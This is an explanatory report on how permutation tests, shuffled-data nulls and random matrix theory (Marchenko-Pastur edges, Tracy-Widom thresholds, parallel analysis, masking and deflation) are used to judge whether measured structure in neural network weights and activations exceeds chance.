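# Empirical null distributions for claims about structure inside neural networks

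## What a reference distribution is and why measurements inside a network need one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and researchers study how it does this by measuring the intermediate numbers. Such a measurement is evidence of structure only if it exceeds what the same analysis gives when the structure is absent. The values that a statistic (any number computed from data) takes when the structure is absent form its null distribution, also called a reference distribution. A null distribution can come from a formula or from recomputing the statistic many times on shuffled or random data, which gives an empirical null.

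The best-known warning about leaving out this comparison comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. The scanner records a signal from thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the researchers tested each voxel for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would pass on average by chance alone. Signals in neighbouring voxels are also correlated, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like anatomical structures. No voxels passed once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even when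 they allowed a 25% chance of a false positive somewhere in the volume.

The lesson applies to any instrument that takes many readings. A reading is meaningful only in comparison with those that the same instrument and the same search produce when there is nothing to find. The largest of these chance readings tends to grow with the number of places searched, and a neural network has a great many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduced this kind of false positive in a language model with random weights.

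### What researchers measure

An activation matrix contains the d numbers that one layer of a language model computes for each of n sentences, with one row per sentence and one column per number. Each column records one dimension of the layer, loosely one neuron, across all the inputs. A weight matrix contains the numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. Training sets these numbers, and they stay the same for every input.

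The spectrum of a matrix is the set of its eigenvalues or singular values. For activations, researchers usually subtract each column's mean to get a centred matrix X and form the covariance matrix XᵀX/(n − 1). Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance of the activations along one direction, called a principal component. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which the layer stretches its input along particular directions.

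Two further tools must themselves be trained. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to rewrite activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features, and often name a feature after the inputs that activate it most.

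The resulting statistics fall into two families. Spectral statistics describe how variance is spread across directions. Examples are the largest eigenvalue and the share of total variance in the first ten components. Association statistics describe how strongly two things vary together, such as a neuron's activation and a label, or the activations of two networks on the same inputs.

Neither family of statistics has a fixed value that it takes when there is no structure. If two columns of independent noise are each scaled to variance 1, their sample correlation r is almost never exactly zero. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1 + |r| and 1 − |r|, so the larger one exceeds 1 in practically every sample. With several hundred columns and only a few hundred rows, the eigenvalues of pure noise spread much further apart. Association statistics have the same problem. If activations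 have more dimensions than there are inputs, a linear probe can usually separate any labelling of those inputs, even one assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore score probes on fresh inputs, but that accuracy also scatters around chance, and interpreting it requires knowing how widely.

### A permutation test on six numbers

Suppose a neuron's activations are 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 on three true sentences and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three false ones. The means are 1.9 and 0.5, a difference of 1.4. The neuron may respond to truth, or six values unrelated to truth may have split this way by chance.

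A permutation test compares the observed statistic with the values it takes when the data are reordered. Here we ignore the labels, list all 20 ways of choosing three of the six values to call "true", and compute the difference of means for each. These 20 differences form the null distribution. They run from −1.4 to 1.4 and come in pairs of opposite sign, because swapping the groups reverses the sign. Only the observed split reaches 1.4. The second largest difference is 0.87, which comes from exchanging 1.7 and 0.9 between the groups. The one-sided p-value is the share of the null distribution at least as large as the observed value, which here is 1/20, or 0.05. A researcher who would have been equally impressed by a difference of −1.4 should count both ends and report 2/20.

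A textbook t-test on the same six numbers gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. That figure is right if the neuron's values follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, which is hard to confirm from six numbers. The permutation test doesn't need that assumption, but its p-value here can't be lower than 1/20.

With 100 true and 100 false sentences there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ splits, and nobody lists them. Researchers draw K random permutations instead and compute

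p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1).

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the difference in mean activation between two groups of inputs for every feature of an SAE. The largest difference was 31.55. The study then randomly relabelled the inputs 200 times, each time recording the largest difference over all features. Those maxima averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, just under 0.005. Other studies use more shuffles, such as *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which looks for the time structure of drifting training data in model weights and used 10,000 shuffles for each test.

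Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds one. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed value is equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 observed and shuffled values. The number of shuffled values that match or beat it therefore takes each value from 0 to K with probability 1/(K + 1). The p-value is the probability that this number is at or below the observed count b, which is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

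The tempting alternative is b/K. It estimates the tail probability without bias and still rejects true null hypotheses too often, because it ignores the error in the estimate. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, a test on b/K rejects a true null in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5%. The zeros do more damage. In an example that Phipson and Smyth take from genomics, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has any effect. About 30 genes nevertheless get b = 0 and hence a p-value of exactly zero under b/K, and no correction for the number of tests can remove a zero. An SAE with 30,000 features would produce the same thirty discoveries. (When the random permutations may repeat, the formula with the added one slightly overstates p, which errs on the safe side.)

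### Why shuffling works at any sample size

The test assumes that the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. In symbols, (z₁, …, zₙ) has the same distribution as (z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ.

To prove this, suppose the neuron's response doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so that its six values are exchangeable. Given the six values, but not which sentence produced each, all 20 splits are equally likely. At most k of them can have a p-value of k/20 or less, so the chance of such a p-value is at most k/20. This holds for any six values, so it also holds on average over all the data sets the experiment could have produced. Therefore P(p ≤ τ) ≤ τ for every τ between 0 and 1, which is the condition a valid p-value must satisfy.

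The argument doesn't require a large sample, a normal distribution, or the difference of means as the statistic. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) state the theorem for any function of the data that the researcher fixes before looking, using either all permutations or a random selection of them. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) repeats that validity requires no assumption about the statistic. This generality is probably the main attraction for work on networks, because a researcher can use the same procedure for a probe's accuracy or the largest of 30,000 differences, and few such quantities have a null distribution in a textbook. An asymptotic null comes from a formula that is exact only as the sizes of the data grow without limit, and each new statistic needs its own derivation.

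The guarantee covers only false positives. Whether the test detects a real effect depends on the statistic. If a neuron's values have the same mean on true and false sentences but vary more on true ones, a test on the difference of means will usually miss the effect. A statistic that compares the two whole distributions is more likely to detect it.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The variables depend on each other, but they are exchangeable because swapping them does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability fails when, for example, neighbouring words in a text resemble each other more than distant ones do.

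The allowed shuffles must also form a mathematical group, which means that reversing one, or doing two in a row, gives another allowed shuffle. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves the random version of the test under this condition and points out that Phipson and Smyth's derivation leaves it out. Some researchers have used "balanced" permutations, which look fairer than a plain shuffle because they fill each new sample with equal numbers from the two old ones. These permutations do not form a mathematical group, and the resulting test gives too many false positives.

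### Efron's narrower sense of "empirical null"

Statisticians also use "empirical null" more specifically, for a null estimated from the bulk of the test results themselves. This usage dates to Efron's *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004). Efron used data from 1,391 patients with HIV to test whether each of six drugs caused mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus, which gave 444 z-values. In theory, a z-value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the drug has no effect on the site. The central peak of the 444 z-values instead had mean −0.35 and standard deviation 1.20. Efron assumed that most drug-site pairs were uninteresting, fitted a normal curve to the peak and used it as the null. This reduced the number of pairs that passed his cutoff from 53 to 35.

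When Efron paired the patients' drug histories with other patients' mutations at random and recomputed the z-values, their standard deviation was about 0.97, which is further from the fitted 1.20 than the theoretical value of 1 is. He argues that patients on different drugs also differ in age, earlier treatment and other ways that nobody had adjusted for. These differences widen the real distribution of z-values, and shuffling removes them along with the effect being tested. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) compares two kinds of hereditary breast cancer and reports 107 genes that differed under the theoretical null and none under the fitted null. The permutation null was nearly the same as the theoretical one.

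This is a serious objection to assuming that shuffling solves every problem, and it also applies to activations, where a label such as "true" may correlate with sentence length or topic. Efron's remedy is harder to apply there because it needs hundreds of comparable statistics, of which he assumes at least 90% are null. A researcher with one large eigenvalue has no such set of statistics from which to estimate the null. Statisticians still use "empirical null" in the narrow sense, and *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (Tian, Zhao and Sun, 2025) starts from it. From here on, this report uses the term in the wide sense, to mean a null distribution obtained by recomputing the statistic on shuffled or random data.

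### Four views on where the null should come from

Researchers can still disagree about which null to use, and the choice can change the result. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activations of language models that is meant to order 75 social roles from micro to macro, and tests it with four permutation nulls of 20,000 shuffles each. Evidence for the ordering was strong when the direction stayed fixed and only the labels were shuffled, but weaker when the direction was rebuilt from the labels after each shuffle. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how pairs of networks arrange the same words. Every observed similarity exceeded all its shuffled counterparts, even when one of the networks had never been trained.

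Some researchers think a formula is enough for the null distribution, because random matrix theory gives the spectrum of pure noise and the matrices in modern networks are large enough for it to apply. Others prefer to shuffle the data, which keeps the actual sample size and distribution of values and destroys only the relation in question. A third group would randomise the network, citing results like the one from the untrained vision transformer, because shuffling the data cannot separate structure produced by training from structure that the architecture and inputs produce on their own. A fourth view is that no null is enough without further evidence, because a statistic can be significant against all of these nulls even if the network doesn't use the structure being measured.

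## The view that a formula from random matrix theory is enough

Random matrix theory describes how the eigenvalues of a large matrix behave when its entries are random. Researchers who rely on it think the null distribution of a spectrum is already known and that recomputing it from shuffled data is wasted effort.

Supporters of this view have a good case. A formula takes almost no computation to evaluate, while an empirical null needs a new eigenvalue decomposition for every shuffle. The amount of computation grows quickly when a researcher tests many matrices, because the p-value from K shuffles can't fall below 1/(K + 1). Someone who tests 1,000 weight matrices and divides the 5% threshold by 1,000 needs about 20,000 shuffles of each, or 20 million decompositions. A formula also shows how the null depends on the dimensions of the matrix, whereas a set of shuffles covers one size. And it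 applies to a trained weight matrix, which has no labels to permute and usually exists in a single copy.

### The noise edge

Take n samples of p independent dimensions, each with mean zero and variance σ². Arrange them in an n × p matrix X and compute the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. As n and p grow with the ratio c = p/n held fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues approaches the Marchenko-Pastur density

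ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²cλ) for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with edges at

λ± = σ²(1 ± √(p/n))².

In the limit, no eigenvalues lie outside these edges, apart from a block of zeros when p exceeds n. The shape of the entries' distribution does not matter, provided its tails are light, so normal, uniform and coin-toss entries all give the same curve.

With n = 2,000 samples and p = 500 dimensions, √(p/n) is 0.5 and the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The true variance is 1 in every direction, yet the sample contains directions with more than twice that variance and others with a quarter of it. With 50,000 samples of the same 500 dimensions, the upper edge drops to 1.21. With 2,000 samples of a layer that has 4,096 dimensions, it rises to 5.91. An eigenvalue of 3 would be strong evidence of structure in the first two cases and unremarkable in the third.

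### How far the largest noise eigenvalue strays

The edge is a limit, and in a finite matrix the largest noise eigenvalue falls a little to one side of it. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, worked out how far for matrices with independent standard normal entries. He subtracts a centre μ from the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX and divides by a scale s, where

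μ = (√(n − 1) + √p)²

s = (√(n − 1) + √p) × (1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3).

The result approaches the Tracy-Widom law as n and p grow. *The Distributions of Random Matrix Theory* gives a definition that amounts to

F₁(x) = exp(−½ ∫ₓ^∞ [q(y) + (y − x)q(y)²] dy),

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and approaches the Airy function for large x. Nobody evaluates this by hand, because software and printed tables supply the percentiles.

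For n = 2,000 and p = 500, μ is 4,498.5 and s is 27.25. Dividing both by 2,000, to match the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, gives a centre of 2.2493 and a scale of 0.0136. The 95th percentile of the Tracy-Widom law is about 0.98, so the 5% threshold is 2.2493 + 0.98 × 0.0136, or 2.263. The mean of the law is about −1.21, so the average largest noise eigenvalue is 2.233, slightly below the edge.

The threshold is only 0.6% above the edge, so at this size a researcher loses little by using the edge. The margin shrinks as the matrix grows. With ten times as many samples and dimensions, the scale falls from 0.0136 to 0.0029. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues in white Wishart*, shows that better constants reduce the approximation's error to the order of min(n, p)^(−2/3).

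### When a real component becomes visible

An eigenvalue above 2.263 would be surprising in noise, but one below it doesn't show that the data are noise, because a real component can be too weak to produce an eigenvalue above that value. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase Transition of the Largest Eigenvalue for Nonnull Complex Sample Covariance Matrices*, studied data in which a few directions have a different variance from all the others. They worked with complex numbers, but the threshold named after them also applies to real-valued data.

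Suppose one direction has true variance ℓσ², with ℓ greater than 1, and all the others have variance σ². If ℓ is at most 1 + √(p/n), the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the noise edge, exactly as it would without the component. If ℓ is larger, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and converges to

σ²ℓ × (1 + (p/n)/(ℓ − 1)).

In the example, the critical value is 1.5. A direction with true variance 2 produces an eigenvalue near 2.5, which is easy to detect but overstates the true variance by a quarter. A direction with true variance 1.4 produces no outlier.

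Shuffling would not help here, because the largest eigenvalue carries almost no trace of the weaker component. More data would help, and the formula shows how much is needed. The component becomes visible once n exceeds p/(ℓ − 1)², which is 3,125 samples for ℓ = 1.4. A researcher can calculate this before collecting any activations, which is probably the theory's most useful advantage over an empirical null.

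*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) gives the same condition for weights. If an N × M matrix consists of noise with variance 1 plus a single learned direction, the size of the learned part must exceed (NM)^(1/4) to produce an outlier. For a 512 × 512 layer, this threshold is about 22.6, half the largest singular value of the noise alone.

### Departures from the law in trained weights

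The theory's assumptions hold for untrained networks because software draws the weights independently from a known distribution with a known variance. The null is therefore true by construction, and there is nothing to estimate. Researchers can then measure how far training has moved each matrix from that null.

Martin and Mahoney sorted layers by this distance. LeNet5, a network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, stays close to the law. Its first fully connected layer has a 2,450 × 500 weight matrix, and after training most of the 500 eigenvalues fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve with its upper edge at about 3.5. A few lie just above the edge, and several clear outliers reach as far as 25. In AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the second fully connected layer matched no Marchenko-Pastur curve, even when Martin and Mahoney adjusted the variance and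 the aspect ratio together. Its eigenvalues had a long tail, and they found similar tails in nearly every large network they examined, including more than 80 layers from language-processing models of the time.

They derived five phases of training and a degenerate sixth from these spectra. They produced all six in MiniAlexNet, a scaled-down AlexNet, mostly by changing the batch size, the number of training examples the network processes between weight updates.

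| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size that produced it in MiniAlexNet's first dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The law fits the whole spectrum | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A little extra mass lies just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+Spikes | The law fits the bulk, with some eigenvalues far above the edge | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk fits less well and runs into a long tail | Between 32 and 2 |
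| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko-Pastur curve fits and there is no clear edge | 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | None; it took an extreme penalty on large weights |

Test accuracy rose as batch size fell, except at the very smallest sizes. Martin and Mahoney conclude that distance from the law reflects how strongly training has organised the weights. They also warn that a Random-like layer need not be random, since its learned part may be too small to show in the spectrum.

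They make little use of the Tracy-Widom law because, they say, a finished network supplies only one copy of each matrix. That seems too cautious, since a researcher can still compare one eigenvalue with a threshold, as in any test, even though one copy isn't enough to check whether the eigenvalue fluctuates as the law predicts. Their caution rarely mattered in practice. The smaller dimension of their matrices was at least about 400, and they estimated that at this size random fluctuation would carry an eigenvalue at most about 0.02 past the edge. Many of the outliers were far beyond that.

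Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, asked how much of a trained spectrum is still random. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the weights before and after training. They also examined published versions of three larger image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. In their main example, a 512 × 512 layer, the trained spectrum looked much like the initial one with some larger singular values added. The strict law no longer fitted, so they used a modified version, setting the lower edge at the smallest observed value and adjusting the upper edge and the variance until the curve matched.

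Their other main test needs no fitted variance. The singular values of a random matrix repel each other, so very small gaps between neighbours are rare. If we rescale the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, a gap of size s has approximately the density

(πs/2) × exp(−πs²/4).

If the values were scattered independently, their gaps would instead have density exp(−s), and very small gaps would be the most common. The random matrix formula holds for a wide class of random matrices, whatever the distribution of their entries. Thamm and colleagues compared it with the observed gaps in 22 layers of eight trained networks, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. The p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so no layer departed from the formula at the 5% level.

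If anything, the agreement is slightly too good. With 22 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the lowest p-value would exceed 0.16 only about 2% of the time. This is probably because the rescaling uses the observed spectrum, and because the test assumes that neighbouring gaps are independent when they are not. Both would make rejections rarer than they should be.

Thamm and colleagues also tested the singular vectors. In a random matrix with m columns, the entries of each vector approximately follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m. Most vectors in the fully connected layers followed this distribution, and the exceptions mainly belonged to the largest singular values. They conclude that learned information is concentrated there and that most of the spectrum is noise.

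One of Thamm and colleagues' own experiments shows that the evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. They trained a network in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. It reached 50.4% test accuracy, against 55.2% with ordinary training, and its second layer looked random on every test. Yet accuracy fell to 42.3% when they put that layer's initial weights back, so the layer had learned something that the tests missed. They explain that the learned change was small compared with the random starting values. They could detect it by analysing the difference between the trained and initial matrices, but that requires the initial weights, which developers seldom publish.

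The two groups disagree about whether the long tails are power laws. Martin and Mahoney say they are, with the density of eigenvalues falling off as λ^(−α), and report exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 for AlexNet's three fully connected layers. Thamm and colleagues obtained the same three exponents but rejected the power law for the first two layers with p = 0.0004. They rejected it in six of the eight layers they tested across four networks. Martin and Mahoney had compared several candidate curves to find the best fit, which can still be a poor one, while Thamm and colleagues also tested whether the best power law fitted well enough to be believable. The exponent may still be a useful summary of a spectrum, but it is weak evidence that trained weights belong to a family of heavy-tailed random matrices.

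A search only for eigenvalues above the upper edge would miss structure at the lower end of the spectrum. In the network whose weights moved furthest from their starting values, Thamm and colleagues found that the singular vectors for the smallest singular values also looked non-random. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) reports the same for pretrained transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their spectra depart from random matrix theory at both ends, and the singular vectors there overlap with the main directions of the activations. Removing the singular values that depart from the theory harms a model's predictions far more than removing values from the bulk.

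### Activations and the detection of hallucination

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies the Marchenko-Pastur law to activations to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements produced by a language model. As the model writes, the method collects the activations of several layers for the most recent tokens (words or pieces of words), computes the spectrum of this window and reduces it to 22 numbers. These include the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko-Pastur density. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, follows these numbers over time to separate hallucinated answers from factual ones.

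Ettori and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random factual one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. On LLaMa-7B it was 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best competing method. Spectra from factual answers were further from the Marchenko-Pastur density than those from hallucinated answers, which they interpret as a drift towards noise when the model hallucinates.

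The researchers produced hallucinated answers by pairing each passage with an unrelated question, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise a mismatch between question and passage rather than hallucination. The AUROC also does not show that the law is the right null for activations. The distance from the law is one input to a trained classifier, and it only has to differ between hallucinated and other answers to be useful. A distance from some other fixed curve might have worked as well.

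Ettori's master's thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), relies more heavily on the theory. It adds a compression method that treats outlying activation eigenvalues as carriers of causal information, projects the network onto the corresponding directions and retrains the smaller network to imitate its earlier version. A misplaced edge would change which directions the method keeps.

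### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that the matrix is large in both dimensions and that its entries are independent, with equal variances and light tails. Activations can violate each of these conditions, and the resulting errors are large compared with the 0.013 gap between the edge and the Tracy-Widom threshold.

The formula is derived for independent samples. If the 2,000 sentences in the example were 1,000 sentences that each appeared twice, the noise edge would be 2.91 instead of 2.25. Real texts are rarely exact duplicates, but sentences from one document resemble each other, which also raises the edge, though by less.

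Unequal variances cause a similar problem. Suppose half of the 500 dimensions have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The average is still 1 and the dimensions are still independent, but a generalisation of the Marchenko-Pastur law puts the upper edge at about 2.83. A researcher who used 2.25 would find many components in pure noise. Rescaling every column to variance 1 first is an easy fix.

Heavy tails are harder to correct for. Martin and Mahoney consider matrices whose entries exceed a large value x with probability proportional to x^(−μ). If μ is below 4, there is no upper edge, and the largest eigenvalue follows a different law, the Fréchet distribution. This eigenvalue keeps growing with the matrix, because a single very large entry can produce an outlier.

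Ettori and colleagues argue that language models meet the conditions because layer normalisation, a standard step in these networks, centres the activations and fixes their variance. But layer normalisation works across the dimensions of one token. It doesn't give each dimension the same variance across tokens or make successive tokens independent. They also point to the large width of the layers, but the windows they recommend contain only 25 to 50 tokens, so the matrix is large in one direction only. They also misstate the detection threshold by requiring a component's true variance to exceed the noise edge, which is 2.25 in the earlier example, when the correct threshold is 1.5. The detector doesn't use this threshold, so its scores are unaffected.

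### Fitting the null to the trained matrix

Another objection is that the noise edge is proportional to the noise variance, which is unknown after training. Researchers estimate the variance from the same spectrum they want to test, so the null depends partly on the data being tested.

Suppose we rescale 500 activation dimensions to variance 1 and find one strong component with an eigenvalue of 50. The eigenvalues must add up to 500, so the other 499 sum to 450 and average 0.90. If they are noise, their upper edge is about 2.03, and a researcher who uses the textbook edge of 2.25 will miss a second component at 2.1. Lowering the edge requires first deciding that the eigenvalue of 50 is not noise, then repeating that decision for each smaller eigenvalue, where the answer becomes less and less obvious.

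Martin and Mahoney, for example, fitted the law to one layer of MiniAlexNet in two ways, using spectra averaged over ten training runs. When they placed the edge where the bulk visibly ended, they counted nine outliers, but the curve predicted more eigenvalues just below the edge than there were. When they matched the density just below the edge instead, they counted 18. They prefer the second fit but admit that it is hard to identify from a single run. The modified law that Thamm and colleagues use is even more flexible, because the variance and the dimensions of the matrix no longer determine its edges. When a curve can be adjusted this much, a good fit to the bulk is only modest evidence that the bulk is noise.

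Despite this objection, a fitted formula is adequate for showing that a matrix contains strong structure, though it is much less reliable for counting components near the edge. LeNet5's largest eigenvalue, for example, is about seven times the fitted edge, and no plausible choice of variance would make it consistent with noise. The spacing test avoids the fitted variance but provides little information about a few large outliers. To estimate a baseline variance, Martin and Mahoney themselves recommend shuffling the entries of the weight matrix at least 100 times and fitting the law to the shuffled spectra.

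## The view that the data should be shuffled: counting real components in a spectrum

Other researchers prefer to compute the noise edge from the data rather than correct a formula whenever the data violate its assumptions. Their usual method, parallel analysis, keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of column-shuffled or simulated data. Psychologists developed it to decide how many abilities lie behind a set of test scores. Counting the directions in an activation matrix that carry more than noise is the same problem, with sentences in place of students and neurons in place of tests.

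Shuffling avoids some of the formula's difficulties automatically. For example, shuffled columns keep their variances, so the shuffled edge is in the right place even when the noise has unequal variances. The analyst doesn't have to fit a noise variance or adjust a curve. The method has also worked well in practice. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) cites a comparison by Peres-Neto and colleagues (2005) of 20 ways to choose the number of components, in which parallel analysis and its variants did best.

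However, shuffling does not account for dependence between sentences. Permuting each column separately breaks up repeated or similar rows, so the upper edge of the shuffled spectrum is too low and pure noise appears to contain components.

### How parallel analysis works

Horn (1965) introduced the method using simulated data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) describes his version, which generates independent random columns with the same variances as the real ones, computes the eigenvalues, and repeats the process. It keeps a component if its eigenvalue exceeds the simulated average. This threshold is lenient because the largest eigenvalue of pure noise exceeds its own average nearly half the time. Later users raised the threshold to the 95th percentile.

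Buja and Eyuboglu (1992) replaced the simulated columns with shuffled ones, so their version doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. It has four steps.

1. Centre each column, usually rescale it to variance 1, and sort the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from largest to smallest.
2. Permute the entries of each column, using a different random order for every column, and compute the eigenvalues again.
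3. Repeat this many times and record the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on.
4. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the threshold for the largest, then the second with the threshold for the second, and stop at the first one that fails.

Each column keeps all its values, so its mean, variance and outliers stay the same. The shuffle destroys the correlation between columns. If two neurons both respond to French sentences, each still has the same number of high activations after the shuffle, but on unrelated sentences.

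Suppose a matrix of 400 sentences and 100 standardised dimensions has leading eigenvalues of 6.0, 3.1 and 1.9. The thresholds from shuffled copies of a matrix this size are roughly 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1. The first two eigenvalues exceed their thresholds and the third does not, so the count is two.

For the largest eigenvalue, comparison with shuffled data is an ordinary permutation test, valid for data of any size if the columns are independent and the rows are exchangeable. Dobriban and Owen use 19 shuffles by default and require the real eigenvalue to exceed the largest eigenvalue from every shuffle, which gives a false positive rate of 1 in 20. The guarantee doesn't extend to the second eigenvalue, because the researcher has by then concluded that the data contain a component, while the shuffled copies still represent data with none.

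### Why shuffling finds the large components

For decades, the case for the full count rested on simulations, until Dobriban supplied a proof. Divide the data matrix by √n and write it as S + N, where S holds a few real components and N is noise. Shuffling acts on the two parts separately. If the noise has independent columns and exchangeable rows, shuffling doesn't change its distribution. Shuffling S preserves its entries, and therefore their sum of squares, but they no longer line up along one direction.

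Let θ be the largest singular value of S, which measures the strength of a single real component. After shuffling, the same sum of squares is spread over a matrix that behaves like noise, and its largest singular value falls to about

θ × (1/√n + 1/√p).

With 2,000 sentences and 500 dimensions, the factor in brackets is 0.067, so the component keeps only about 7% of its strength. If what remains is negligible, the shuffled spectrum ends at the true noise edge, so comparing the real eigenvalues with the end of the shuffled spectrum is the same as comparing them with that edge.

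Dobriban's theorem shows that as n and p grow, with probability tending to one, parallel analysis keeps every component that stays clearly above the noise edge and none that stays clearly below it. The theorem doesn't cover components close to the edge. Beyond the first component, then, parallel analysis has only an asymptotic guarantee, although many people choose it because it doesn't rely on asymptotic formulas.

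The theorem applies only when there are many columns and each component involves more than a few of them. In Dobriban's simulations, the method was almost never wrong with 1,000 columns but unreliable with three. With so few columns, the component makes up a large part of each column's variance, and shuffling turns all of that variance into apparent noise.

A component confined to one column doesn't stand out from the null. Shuffling only reorders the entries of that column, which leaves its length and therefore its singular value unchanged, so the null contains an eigenvalue as large as the real one. This makes sense for a method that looks for correlation between columns, but it means that a single neuron with a huge variance will not count as a component. In practice, a component doesn't need to span many columns. Dobriban found that spanning six of 300 columns was enough for a component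 of moderate strength.

### The masking problem

Parallel analysis misses smaller components for two reasons. Some lie below the noise edge, where no test on the eigenvalues can detect them. Others lie well above it, but a stronger component hides them, an effect Dobriban calls shadowing.

With n = 400 and p = 100 again, and every column scaled to variance 1, a strong component that accounts for 90% of each column's variance has an eigenvalue of about 90 and leaves a variance of 0.1 per column. At this ratio of columns to rows, the edge for noise of variance 1 is 2.25, so the edge for the remaining noise is about 0.1 × 2.25, or 0.225. A second component with an eigenvalue of 1.0 is clearly real, because its eigenvalue is more than four times that edge.

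But the shuffled columns still have variance 1 because shuffling doesn't change a column's values. The upper edge of their eigenvalue spectrum is 2.25, and the second-largest shuffled eigenvalue is only slightly lower, so parallel analysis rejects the second component and gives a count of one.

In Dobriban's approximation, the excess comes from the strong component, which has θ² = 90. The factor in brackets is 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15, so the square of what remains after shuffling is 90 × 0.15² = 2.025. Adding the real noise edge of 0.225 gives 2.25, so nine tenths of the apparent noise comes from the scrambled strong component.

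If strong components account for a share w of every column's variance, the shuffled edge is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − w). Collecting more sentences won't solve this, because the eigenvalues of shuffled standardised columns always average 1, so the largest can't fall below 1.

Dobriban demonstrated this on data with 500 samples, 300 columns and two components. He fixed the weaker component at a strength that the method detects easily when both are equally strong, and increased the strength of the other. The method began to make errors when the stronger component was about four times as strong as the weaker, and it consistently found only one component when the ratio exceeded about six.

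Masking hides real components but never adds false ones, so it doesn't increase the risk of false discoveries. However, it can wrongly support a claim that a layer is low-dimensional, because it makes the component count too low.

### Deflation, deterministic thresholds and sign flips

The direct remedy is deflation, in which the researcher subtracts each accepted component from the data and computes the next null from what remains. In the example, the remaining columns have variance 0.1 and the new edge is 0.225, so the component with an eigenvalue of 1.0 passes.

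Each subtraction also lowers the threshold for the next component, which can let through one component after another. Dobriban and Owen found an extreme case when they compared four methods on genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, with one column for each of 9,730 variants on chromosome 22.

| Method | What an eigenvalue must exceed | Components kept |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | The eigenvalue of the same rank in all 20 shuffled copies | 212 |
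| Deterministic parallel analysis | The calculated upper edge of the noise | 122 |
| Deterministic, with deflation | The edge recalculated after each subtraction | 1,042 |
| Deflation with a raised threshold | The level at which the component's direction can be estimated well | 4 |

Plain deflation kept every component, since a centred matrix with 1,043 rows has at most 1,042. Dobriban and Owen think every count except 4 is too high, and that 4 errs on the cautious side because plots of the data show groupings in the first eight components. Ordinary parallel analysis kept more components than its deterministic version because it compares the 150th eigenvalue with the 150th shuffled eigenvalue, which lies well inside the noise. Neighbouring genetic variants are inherited together, so the columns would be correlated even in a single uniform population, and this probably raised the counts further.

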